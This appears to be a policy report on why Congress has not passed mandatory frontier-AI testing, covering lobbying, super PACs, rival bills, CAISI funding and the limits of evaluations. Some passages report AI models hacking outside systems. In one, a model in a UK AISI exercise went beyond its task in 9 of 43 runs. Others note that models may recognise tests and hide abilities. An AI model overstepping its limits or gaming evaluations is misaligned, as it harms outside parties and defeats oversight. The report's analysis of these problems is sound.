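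Commenting on a bill before the public can read it is the least visible way to influence it. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that in September 2026, AI developers and advocacy groups were sending Senate staff their reactions to the unpublished draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar. Staff need this help because developers know far more about what a test involves. A company that says a deadline is impossible may be right, but staff have few ways to check.

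Executives also testify before Congress. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable models. Two years later he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Republicans who already disliked licensing could cite his second statement, though it probably changed few minds on a committee that Cruz chaired.

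Companies can also promise to do voluntarily what a bill would require, which lets a member of Congress oppose a mandate without opposing testing. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the Biden White House in July 2023 that they would have their models tested before release. Six companies signed the accord with Trump on outside auditors in September 2026.

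The harshest method is to threaten a member's seat. Most districts are safe for one party, so an incumbent's main risk is losing a primary, where turnout is low and a few million dollars can pay for most of the advertising. Leading the Future copied this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political network, and hired one of Fairshake's strategists. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, and claimed credit when he lost. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a law on digital dollars that the industry had sought. AI investors concluded from this that the method was worth trying, though the sequence doesn't prove that Congress passed the law out of fear of Fairshake.

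### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, a New York State assemblyman and former computer engineer. He had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's frontier safety law, and was running for an open House seat in Manhattan. The district is heavily Democratic, so the June 23 primary would effectively decide the election.

The network spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Committees that favor AI safeguards spent about $19 million for him, including roughly $15 million from Public First. He lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, by 35.0 percent to 39.1 percent, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

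It's hard to credit Leading the Future with Bores's loss, since his allies outspent it by more than two to one. Lasher was the favorite and had the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler's endorsement, and a super PAC funded by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Bores lost by only about four points, so the $8 million of attacks could have made the difference, but so could Bloomberg's money or Nadler's endorsement.

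Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat a supporter of AI regulation, but the winner, Lasher, also supported it. He had campaigned on AI safety too, and on election night he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

The spending may have been aimed mainly at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". Bores warned during the campaign that the attacks would deter other lawmakers, according to Newsday (2026). By October he instead said that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

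Leading the Future's threat did not prevent Congress from having bills to vote on. If it had worked well, fewer members should have proposed mandates after it. Eight of the twelve main proposals since 2023 came after the group began, and five of those came after Bores's defeat and the FRONTIER Act's introduction a month later. Some members may still have kept quiet out of fear, and they would not appear on a list of sponsors.

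### The November results

Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Over the two years, nearly all of the network's attack spending targeted Bores.

The network's largest expense in the November election was the $5.2 million, by Citation Needed's count, that it spent supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican whom the network had helped in a House primary, lost too. Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his House seat, but Rhett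 Marques, an Alabama Republican it had backed in a primary, lost. White (2026), who gives these examples in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

Most of that money came from the crypto industry, and Republicans lost across the country that night for reasons unrelated to AI. The results are therefore weak evidence that AI money drives voters away, though they are better evidence that it can't protect a candidate in a bad year for their party.

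A network can still report a high success rate by giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how this worked for Fairshake, which claimed to have backed the winner in about 92 percent of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake also spent heavily against Brown again, and this time he won. White argues that these networks have power in Congress largely because members fear them, and that members now have less to fear. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

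### What political scientists know about lobbying

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, is the best-known study of whether money decides policy fights in Washington. They asked a random sample of lobbyists what they had most recently worked on, then followed the resulting 98 issues through two Congresses, from 1999 to 2002. The random sample avoided the usual mistake of studying only famous fights that money seemed to decide.

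*Lobbying and Policy Change* compared the resources on each side of an issue with the outcome and found only a weak relationship. One reason is that a rich company often has poorer groups as allies and other rich companies as opponents, so the two sides tend to be more evenly matched than the wealth of any one member would suggest. Defending current policy was a much clearer advantage than having more resources. On about 60 percent of the issues, policy hadn't changed after four years. Defenders can win by stopping a bill at any stage, while its supporters have to succeed at every stage.

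This makes the failure of evaluation mandates weaker evidence of overwhelming industry pressure than it looks. Suppose that a proposal facing no unusual industry pressure would fail 60 percent of the time over a few years, and that one facing overwhelming pressure would always fail. A proposal's failure would then raise the odds that it faced overwhelming pressure, rather than no unusual pressure, by a factor of only about 1.7 (1 divided by 0.6). The 60 percent is a rough estimate for proposals facing no unusual pressure, because it comes from issues with all levels of pressure. If the true rate is higher, the failure is even weaker evidence.

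Baumgartner and colleagues argued that existing policy already reflects the victories of wealthy interests in earlier fights, so those interests can win simply by keeping things as they are. They therefore did not conclude that money is unimportant. Their argument applies less well to frontier AI. The United States had no testing mandate in 2023 because the technology was new, so AI companies were lucky to start with the advantage of defending the status quo, without having had to defeat a mandate first.

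The study is also a limited guide to 2026. Its data predate super PACs, which became possible after court decisions in 2010, and it covers issues that lobbyists were already working on. If a member of Congress never drafts a bill because a donor would object, lobbyists have nothing to fight and the issue never enters the sample.

### Whether the industry can block but not pass

If defenders of the status quo have the advantage, companies should be good at stopping bills and bad at passing them. Their record on passing bills fits that prediction well. In 2024, Congress did not make the AI Safety Institute permanent, though many technology companies had asked it to. In 2025, it twice dropped preemption of state AI laws from major bills, once by a Senate vote of 99–1.

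The first half is harder to establish, because a bill's failure does not show who stopped it. Better evidence would be a member of Congress who withdrew support after a threat, or a testing clause that was removed from a draft at a company's request. Tanglis and O'Grady offer neither. The timing also limits how much the super PACs can explain, since no mandate advanced in 2023 or 2024, before Leading the Future existed. Google, Meta and Microsoft were already lobbying heavily in those years, so their lobbying may have contributed, and may have discouraged senators from drafting a mandate at all.

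Leading the Future mainly wants a national law that overrides state laws, so blocking federal bills would not achieve its aim. Each year that Congress does nothing gives states more time to legislate. A company opposed to all regulation might be content with a deadlocked Congress if the states were deadlocked too, but California, New York and Illinois have all acted.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic came to ask for federal rules

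The companies also want different things. Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version of California's SB 1047 in 2024 and later endorsed other state bills. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that rules for frontier models should be federal. In March 2025 it asked the White House to relieve developers of state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the government.

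By 2026 OpenAI had moved toward compulsory rules. In June it proposed mandatory CAISI evaluations, without a power to block releases. On September 9 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, cited "a new chapter in AI capabilities" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned, according to Gold. Within a week, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) contrasted the industry's increasingly urgent warnings with the lack of urgency in Washington.

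On one reading, the companies meant what they said. Their models had broken into outside systems that summer, and they had seen test results that the public had not. A mandatory evaluation would bind OpenAI and Anthropic before almost anyone else, so they seem unlikely to have requested it insincerely. If OpenAI had cared only about state laws, it could have kept asking Congress to preempt them without offering to accept testing.

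On the other reading, companies accepted testing requirements to get preemption. The White House had pushed for preemption without developer duties and failed, so a company that wanted state laws gone needed a bill Democrats could support. Lehane's deadline fits this reading well. The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft would have preempted state laws, and Republicans still controlled both chambers. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported in early October that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress, which would probably offer them worse terms.

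The second reading fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which had backed state laws. Brad Carson, whose group ARI attacked the FRONTIER Act's preemption, also leads one of Public First's super PACs, so some of the groups opposing preemption had ties to Anthropic's money. Critics suspect instead that Anthropic favors rules that would help its own business. A large developer with a safety staff can absorb the cost of an audit more easily than a smaller rival. This objection is weaker against bills that exempt smaller companies from the most expensive requirements, as the FRONTIER Act does.

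Both companies also had a practical reason to want a statute. Axios reports that in the months before Lehane's post, the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model and delayed the release of OpenAI's latest one. A law with fixed tests and deadlines would be easier to plan around than a president's discretion, even for a company that doubted the tests were necessary.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would both leave state laws in place, so OpenAI's response to them should help show whether it wants testing for its own sake. Support for either bill would be good evidence that it does. Opposition would be harder to interpret, because both bills would also let the government block a model, a power OpenAI has opposed since June.

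## The view that supporters never built a large enough coalition

A bill can also fail without powerful opponents if too few members support it. The loudest supporters of mandatory testing are populists, politicians on the left and right who distrust large companies and think ordinary people will bear the harms of AI. They attract a lot of attention, but there are few of them in Congress, and none has the power to decide which bills get a vote. On this view, mandatory testing had so little support that committee chairs and lobbyists hardly needed to block it.

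On September 15, 2026, Lori Trahan spoke in Washington at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" that also featured Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent. In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) attributes this odd pairing to the growing backlash to AI. But neither man could schedule a vote, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said the same day that he saw no AI proposal far enough along to get one, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Several Republican senators said their policy lunch that day had not discussed AI regulation in any depth.

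### From licensing to testing

Hawley and Blumenthal have led this alliance in the Senate since 2023. That June they introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. The two senators also published a more ambitious framework in September 2023, but it never became a bill. It called for an independent body that would license companies developing the most advanced general-purpose models and have the power to audit them.

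Two years later they introduced a less demanding bill, S. 2938. It would bar developers from releasing a covered model unless they took part in the Energy Department's tests, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. The department would have 90 days to set up the program. On request, developers would hand over code, training data and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, which could include licensing. The bill authorizes no money for this work, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

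The program would look for a wide range of harms, including a model escaping control, a model helping a foreign adversary build a weapon, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets." This breadth gives people with different worries a reason to support the bill. It would also make the program harder to run, because a laboratory test can show whether a model breaks into a practice network but not whether it will put accountants out of work.

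The department would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines partly as AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks. These could include "potential nationalization or other strategic measures." The bill asks only for proposals, but a Republican who wants a smaller government would have trouble defending that phrase to constituents.

In its first nine months the bill gained one supporter beyond its two authors. Marsha Blackburn cosponsored it in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her seat on the Commerce Committee and her subcommittee chairmanship might give her enough influence to get the bill considered, though industry opposition could still stop it. No markup followed. In June, Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page for people writing to Congress about the bill, listed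 cosponsors from two states and only one of the committee's 28 members. So none of the committee's 13 Democrats had signed on, and the bill would have needed most of their votes. No House member appears to have introduced a companion, a matching bill that lets both chambers work on a proposal at once.

### The letter and hearing of September 2026

In a letter that September, Hawley and Blumenthal cited the summer's incidents to warn congressional leaders that Congress could not put off legislation much longer. Solender reports that they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms", groups of models acting together, had hacked into public websites and "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do.

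Hawley made the bill sound modest to reporters. According to Roll Call, he said he was glad the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and wanted to "put a little more process around it". This was a sensible way to approach colleagues who did not want to cross Trump, but it undersold a bill with such large fines.

Hawley chairs a Homeland Security subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a hearing he held there on September 30 about AI models that had hacked outside systems. Marius Hobbhahn, founder of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their operators, recommended mandatory evaluations while companies develop models and use them internally. Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938. Hawley had also invited Sam Altman,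 who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before.

Most of the subcommittee's other Republicans stayed closer to Trump's position. Rick Scott of Florida said the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life and that the country had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but did not want to fall behind China. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, came closest to a middle position, asking witnesses about transparency and the reporting of incidents. These remarks did not commit anyone to a vote, but Hawley had not won over even the Republicans on the panel he led.

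### What joins the partners and what divides them

Hawley's interest in AI began with its effects on families. He told Axios (*Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*, 2026) that his views hardened when he met parents whose children had come to harm after talking to chatbots. He also expects data centers to raise household electricity bills. His June op-ed, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026), covers jobs, data centers and safety. It opens with hundreds of residents of Festus, Missouri, filling a school gymnasium for a local government meeting.

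Senators Hawley and Blumenthal gave similar reasons for S. 2938 in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Hawley's office. Hawley cited national security, civil liberties and protections for workers. Blumenthal cited infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties, and accused AI companies of rushing unsafe products to market. Both senators also think the companies cannot be trusted to judge their own products.

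The two parties mean different things by some of these words. Reason, a libertarian magazine, attacked Hawley's campaign against Section 230, arguing that Democrats wanted to force platforms to remove more content while Republicans thought they already removed too much. Members with opposite aims can vote together to repeal a company's legal protection, each hoping the courts will rule their way. A testing program would be harder to agree on because its evaluators would need a single definition of a threat to civil liberties.

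Hawley's support for liability brings him closer to Democrats and further from his own party, which has long tried to limit lawsuits against business. The day before the hearing, he announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Democrats praised the idea. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified, wanted strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to prove recklessness under Hawley's plan, but not under Ohm's.

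Loyalty to Trump has also strained the alliance. Hawley's vote against certifying the 2020 election damaged his work with Democrats on technology, though he has since repaired the damage, according to a Politico story summarized in Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). Now his position on AI separates him from the president. Hawley and Cruz may also both run for president in 2028, and they are already promoting rival economic programs, according to Political Wire's *GOP 2028 Hopefuls Clash Over Party’s Economic Direction* (2026). Cruz therefore had little personal reason to give Hawley a legislative victory.

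Groups outside Congress agree on more, but their conditions would lose Republican votes. ARI (2026) and other organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders on September 16. They asked, at a minimum, for mandatory independent evaluations, binding government standards, and a federal floor that left states free to go further. S. 2938, the best-known bipartisan bill, would provide the evaluations and leave state laws alone, but it fell short of what its natural allies wanted because it sets no safety standard that a model must meet. Their other demands would have driven away Republicans who insisted on preempting state laws.

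### How the partners' other bills fared

The same senators won much more support for bills about children. The GUARD Act, which Hawley introduced in October 2025 with Blumenthal among the cosponsors, would ban "AI companions" (chatbots that imitate a friend or partner) for minors. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). By that December, five Republican and seven Democratic senators had signed on, according to his office's *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025). Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a nearly identical House bill, PYMNTS reports.

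The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026. The vote was 22–0, despite what Hawley called a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry", according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*.

Dick Durbin, the Judiciary Committee's senior Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act with Hawley in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, so that someone harmed by a chatbot could sue its maker. Hawley compared this to a parent suing over a defective toy (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, lists four grounds for a lawsuit: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, joined as cosponsors in March 2026.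 As of June, the bill had not advanced, according to wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*.

| Bill | Lead senators | What it would do | Committee | Furthest stage found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Require government testing of frontier models | Commerce | Referral |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Durbin, Hawley | Let people sue AI developers under product liability law | Judiciary | Referral |
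| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Ban AI companions for minors | Judiciary | Unanimous committee approval |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Blackburn, Blumenthal | Protect minors on online platforms | Commerce | Unanimous committee approval |

The comparison weakens two explanations for why S. 2938 has not passed. The first is that its sponsors had no seat on the Commerce Committee. Blumenthal had none when the committee unanimously approved his Kids Online Safety Act in August 2026 (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*), and Durbin and Hawley both sat on Judiciary, which did not help the AI LEAD Act. The second is that Congress would not act against technology companies at all. It was willing to do so to some extent when the victims were children. Parents who had lost a child watched the Judiciary Committee vote on the GUARD Act, whereas a bill to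 detect future catastrophes has few victims who can attend a markup.

Even the GUARD Act shows the limits of the alliance. It has been on the Senate's calendar since May 11, and Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* lists no later action. Hawley demanded an immediate vote and threatened to force one, but Thune controlled the floor. Cruz also introduced a milder bill with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that would restrict chatbots only for children under 13 and would not require companies to verify ages, according to The Daily Signal. Privacy and civil liberties groups objected that the GUARD Act's language was too broad, The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports. A children's bill that won 22 votes out of 22 could not quickly reach the floor, so a testing bill with three sponsors had little chance.

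### Public concern and how people vote

Voters are far more worried about AI than this record suggests. In October 2026, AP-NORC, a polling center that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. It found that 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

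Neither question is about testing. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still prefer voluntary rules, or want chatbots kept away from children and have no opinion on audits. The Quinnipiac figure also combines mild concern with serious fear. These polls suggest that a mandate would be popular if Congress passed one, but they are much weaker evidence that voters would punish a senator who ignored the issue.

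The midterms offer little sign of such punishment. Concern about AI was widespread in 2026 but probably decided few votes. The cost of living dominated the election, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Political Wire. AI may have influenced some votes through that issue, since Hawley and others blame data centers for higher power bills, and the winning candidate in South Carolina used "Data Center Darline" as an insult. But being angry about an electricity bill is different from wanting the government to check whether a model can design a pathogen.

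Before the election, Winsor argued in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (2026) that large majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted tougher rules for AI, yet neither party had made the issue its own. He found Democratic leaders particularly reluctant. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist, told Politico that politicians who took up the issue would probably attract voters from outside their own party. If Winsor and Roe are right, the coalition was small partly because party leaders did not try to enlarge it, and low interest among voters in 2026 is weak evidence of how they would respond to a party that campaigned on testing.

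### Why blocking was easier than building

The populists have won one large fight, helping to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. Hawley opposed it, as did nearly every senator by the end. Mollenkamp's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* describes several bills to regulate AI that followed the vote. The senators who had opposed the moratorium did not form a majority for any of these bills.

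Supporters of a new law have to accept the same text, including which department runs the tests, the threshold for coverage, the penalties and what happens to state laws. Opponents can reject a proposal for different reasons. One senator could vote against the moratorium on state AI laws to protect musicians, another to protect children, and a third because they believed states should make their own laws.

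A majority that favors testing can disappear over the details of a bill. Suppose that 80 senators want some kind of testing law, that a bill has five disputed provisions, and that each of the 80 has an independent 90 percent chance of accepting each provision. A given senator then has about a 59 percent chance of accepting all five, and the bill would get about 47 votes. The other 33 senators who want testing would vote against it along with the 20 who don't, even though most of the 33 would object to only one provision. A skilled sponsor should do better, because many real senators would accept a provision they disliked in return for one they wanted. But bargaining takes time and something to trade, and Hawley and Blumenthal had little of either once the Senate was preparing to leave for the elections.

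### What three names can and cannot show

Neither chamber has voted on a mandate, so the number of cosponsors is the closest available measure of its support, but it is a poor one. By December 2025, 12 senators had signed on to the GUARD Act. Only five of them sat on the Judiciary Committee, yet all 22 committee members voted for the bill in April. Senators who have no strong view on a bill often see no reason to cosponsor it, but some will vote for it when they have to choose. The gap between cosponsors and votes would surely be smaller for S. 2938, since voting against a testing program is easier to explain than voting against protection for children.

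Supporters of testing are also spread over rival bills. Besides the three senators on S. 2938, Warner and Schiff have introduced their own mandates. Four of the senators behind Mitt Romney's 2024 approval bill are still in office: Jack Reed, Angus King, Maggie Hassan and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican. At least nine sitting senators, three of them Republicans, have therefore formally backed some mandate, which is three times the number on S. 2938 but far short of 60.

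More lawmakers express concern about AI's risks than sponsor bills to require safety evaluations. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the network MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). In *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*, Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) quote Thune as saying of rules for frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me". But lawmakers who take the risks seriously do not necessarily support a mandate. Thom Tillis rejected Trump's word "hoax" but still wanted industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law.

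The lack of votes is partly a result of weak support, because leaders rarely give floor time to bills they expect to fail, but it also helps keep support weak. A senator who never has to vote on testing can express concern about AI without choosing a bill, and sponsors cannot tell which provisions are losing them votes. A Commerce markup would at least have shown whether the committee's 13 Democrats objected to S. 2938 or simply had not got around to signing on.

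## The view that Congress was right not to pass these bills

Some members who did not cosponsor a testing bill may have thought it was a bad bill. On this view, Congress was right not to act, because it should be slow to regulate a technology that few of its members understand. Critics say that the tests are too crude for the law to rely on, that presidents or large companies would misuse the process, that the government has too few testers, and that any definition of a frontier model will soon be out of date.

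### What the tests can and cannot show

Even supporters of government testing admit that the methods are immature. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants CAISI to have far more money, notes that testers have to experiment with the tools around a model to find the most it can do, and read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it failed only because a question was flawed. The institute also calls testing for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behavior) an open research problem.

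Developers admit to similar limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) warns that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes. A model that recognizes a test could behave unusually well or conceal what it can do.

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If Anthropic cannot confidently rule out misalignment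 in its own models, a critic can fairly ask how the Energy Department would do it within months of a law passing.

Part of the problem, though, was limited access, which a law could fix. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has since begun giving METR the kind of access its own employees have. A law could require every developer to give evaluators that access and the right to publish.

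Better access will not settle every dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A law that requires only testing and disclosure can work despite that sort of disagreement, but under a law that blocks a model once it crosses a threshold, the disagreement would lead to a lawsuit.

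Government tests can discover dangerous behavior in AI models, but the tests themselves can do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute gave to the model Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately left it connected to the internet and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the result is a poor guide to how often a released model would do this. A mandate would lead to more such tests, so it would need rules on containment.

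The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. A persuasive email written by a model could be used for advertising or fraud, and the model has no information about which, so no test of the model alone will reveal the danger. This is a good argument against expecting a test to certify a model as safe. It is weaker for an ability such as breaking into a power company's network, which officials would want to know about no matter who might use it.

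Congress has required tests before the science was mature. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, it made drug companies show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Researchers published the trial that became the model for modern randomized drug testing ten years later, in 1948. The Food and Drug Administration could demand better evidence as methods improved, without a new law each time. S. 2938 would likewise list the harms to look for and leave the Energy Department to work out the tests.

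The comparison with drugs is limited, since a drug has a fixed formula and a stated use and cannot act differently because it is in a trial. Aviation regulators also started when their field was young, but they learned much of what they know from crashes, and nobody wants to learn about catastrophic AI risks that way. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares AI testing with the government's crash tests of cars, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles and do not need approval to sell a new model.

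METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than testing one model at its release. This view favors the FRONTIER Act, with its assessments every six months, over S. 2938, which ties testing to release.

### Political abuse and capture

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* quotes Dean Ball, by then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calling S. 2938 "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." The bill as written contains no such veto over a developer that cooperates. But a hostile official could keep asking for more code and data before accepting that a developer had cooperated. The permanent system the department must recommend might also include licensing.

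The events of 2026 partly support this worry. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as the result of a struggle among people the president listened to. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its findings had little influence. In April, the White House had removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the White House was hostile to Anthropic.

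Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The ban does not appear to cover everything, since NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, still lists later items on Chinese models. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and money.

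Supporters of a mandate can reply that all this happened without one. The president already has ways to stop a model, and a statute could require him to use a narrower one, as the FRONTIER Act would with its temporary emergency orders. An approval requirement like the one in the MONITOR Act offers less protection against abuse, since an administration could punish a company by leaving its application unanswered. Fear of abuse is therefore a good reason to reject licensing, but it is a weaker reason to reject required testing.

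Another danger is capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress to be stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He considered it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have displaced so much state law. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI safety laws, objected that the draft set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

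This episode is evidence that a large developer would try to shape a mandate in its own favor. But voluntary testing gives developers even more control, because they choose their evaluators and set the terms. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, a sensible rule that Anthropic could also drop. The FRONTIER Act would not remove the problem, since each very large developer would still hire its own assessor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly hired the credit-rating agencies that rated their products, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. Federal licensing would help only if the government was willing to revoke a license.

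### CAISI's budget and staff

CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year. A federal technology fund also lent it a total of $10 million for fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which IFP calculates brought its budget to about $15 million a year. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, so unless CAISI saved some of the loan, its budget is back to $10 million.

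The center's headcount is harder to establish. Britain's institute has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year and adds allowances for overhead, contracts and computing. With those included, $15 million pays for about 33 people and $10 million for about 22. The center has also had no permanent director since Burns's successor resigned.

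Both parties have accepted that this is too little. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Jay Obernolte in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the administration then asked for a large increase for CAISI, although it wanted to cut NIST's laboratory funding as a whole. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill to establish the center in law.

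Obernolte called the $20 million a year in his own bill "insufficient," according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He said nobody could yet know the right amount. The committee's chair, Brian Babin of Texas, supported more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill.

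| Level of funding for CAISI | Amount a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Roll Call |
| House Science Committee's bill | $20 million | Roll Call |
| Estimate for a center running basic tests | $26 million | IFP |
| Administration's request, fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Gates and Szakal |
| Estimate for a fully equipped center | $84 million | IFP |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | Roll Call |

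IFP based its estimates on the center's current tasks, and mandatory tests with deadlines would probably cost more. If six developers each released four covered models a year, testers would have to start a new evaluation about every 15 days, and any shortage of staff would delay a release. The Energy Department, which would do the testing under S. 2938, has more scientists than the center but would get no new money for the work.

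The usual answer is that the government will build the capacity to test AI systems once the law requires developers to submit to testing. Congress has little reason to pay for a large testing staff when developers can refuse the tests, and experts have little reason to join an office whose findings others can ignore. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that interest in "beefing up CAISI" might come suddenly after a frightening event.

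Drug regulation only partly supports this answer. From 1938, the FDA had a legal duty to review new drugs, but companies were still complaining of long delays half a century later. Reviews became much faster after 1992, when Congress let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. The duty created the demand for staff, but Congress had to pass a separate law to fund enough of them.

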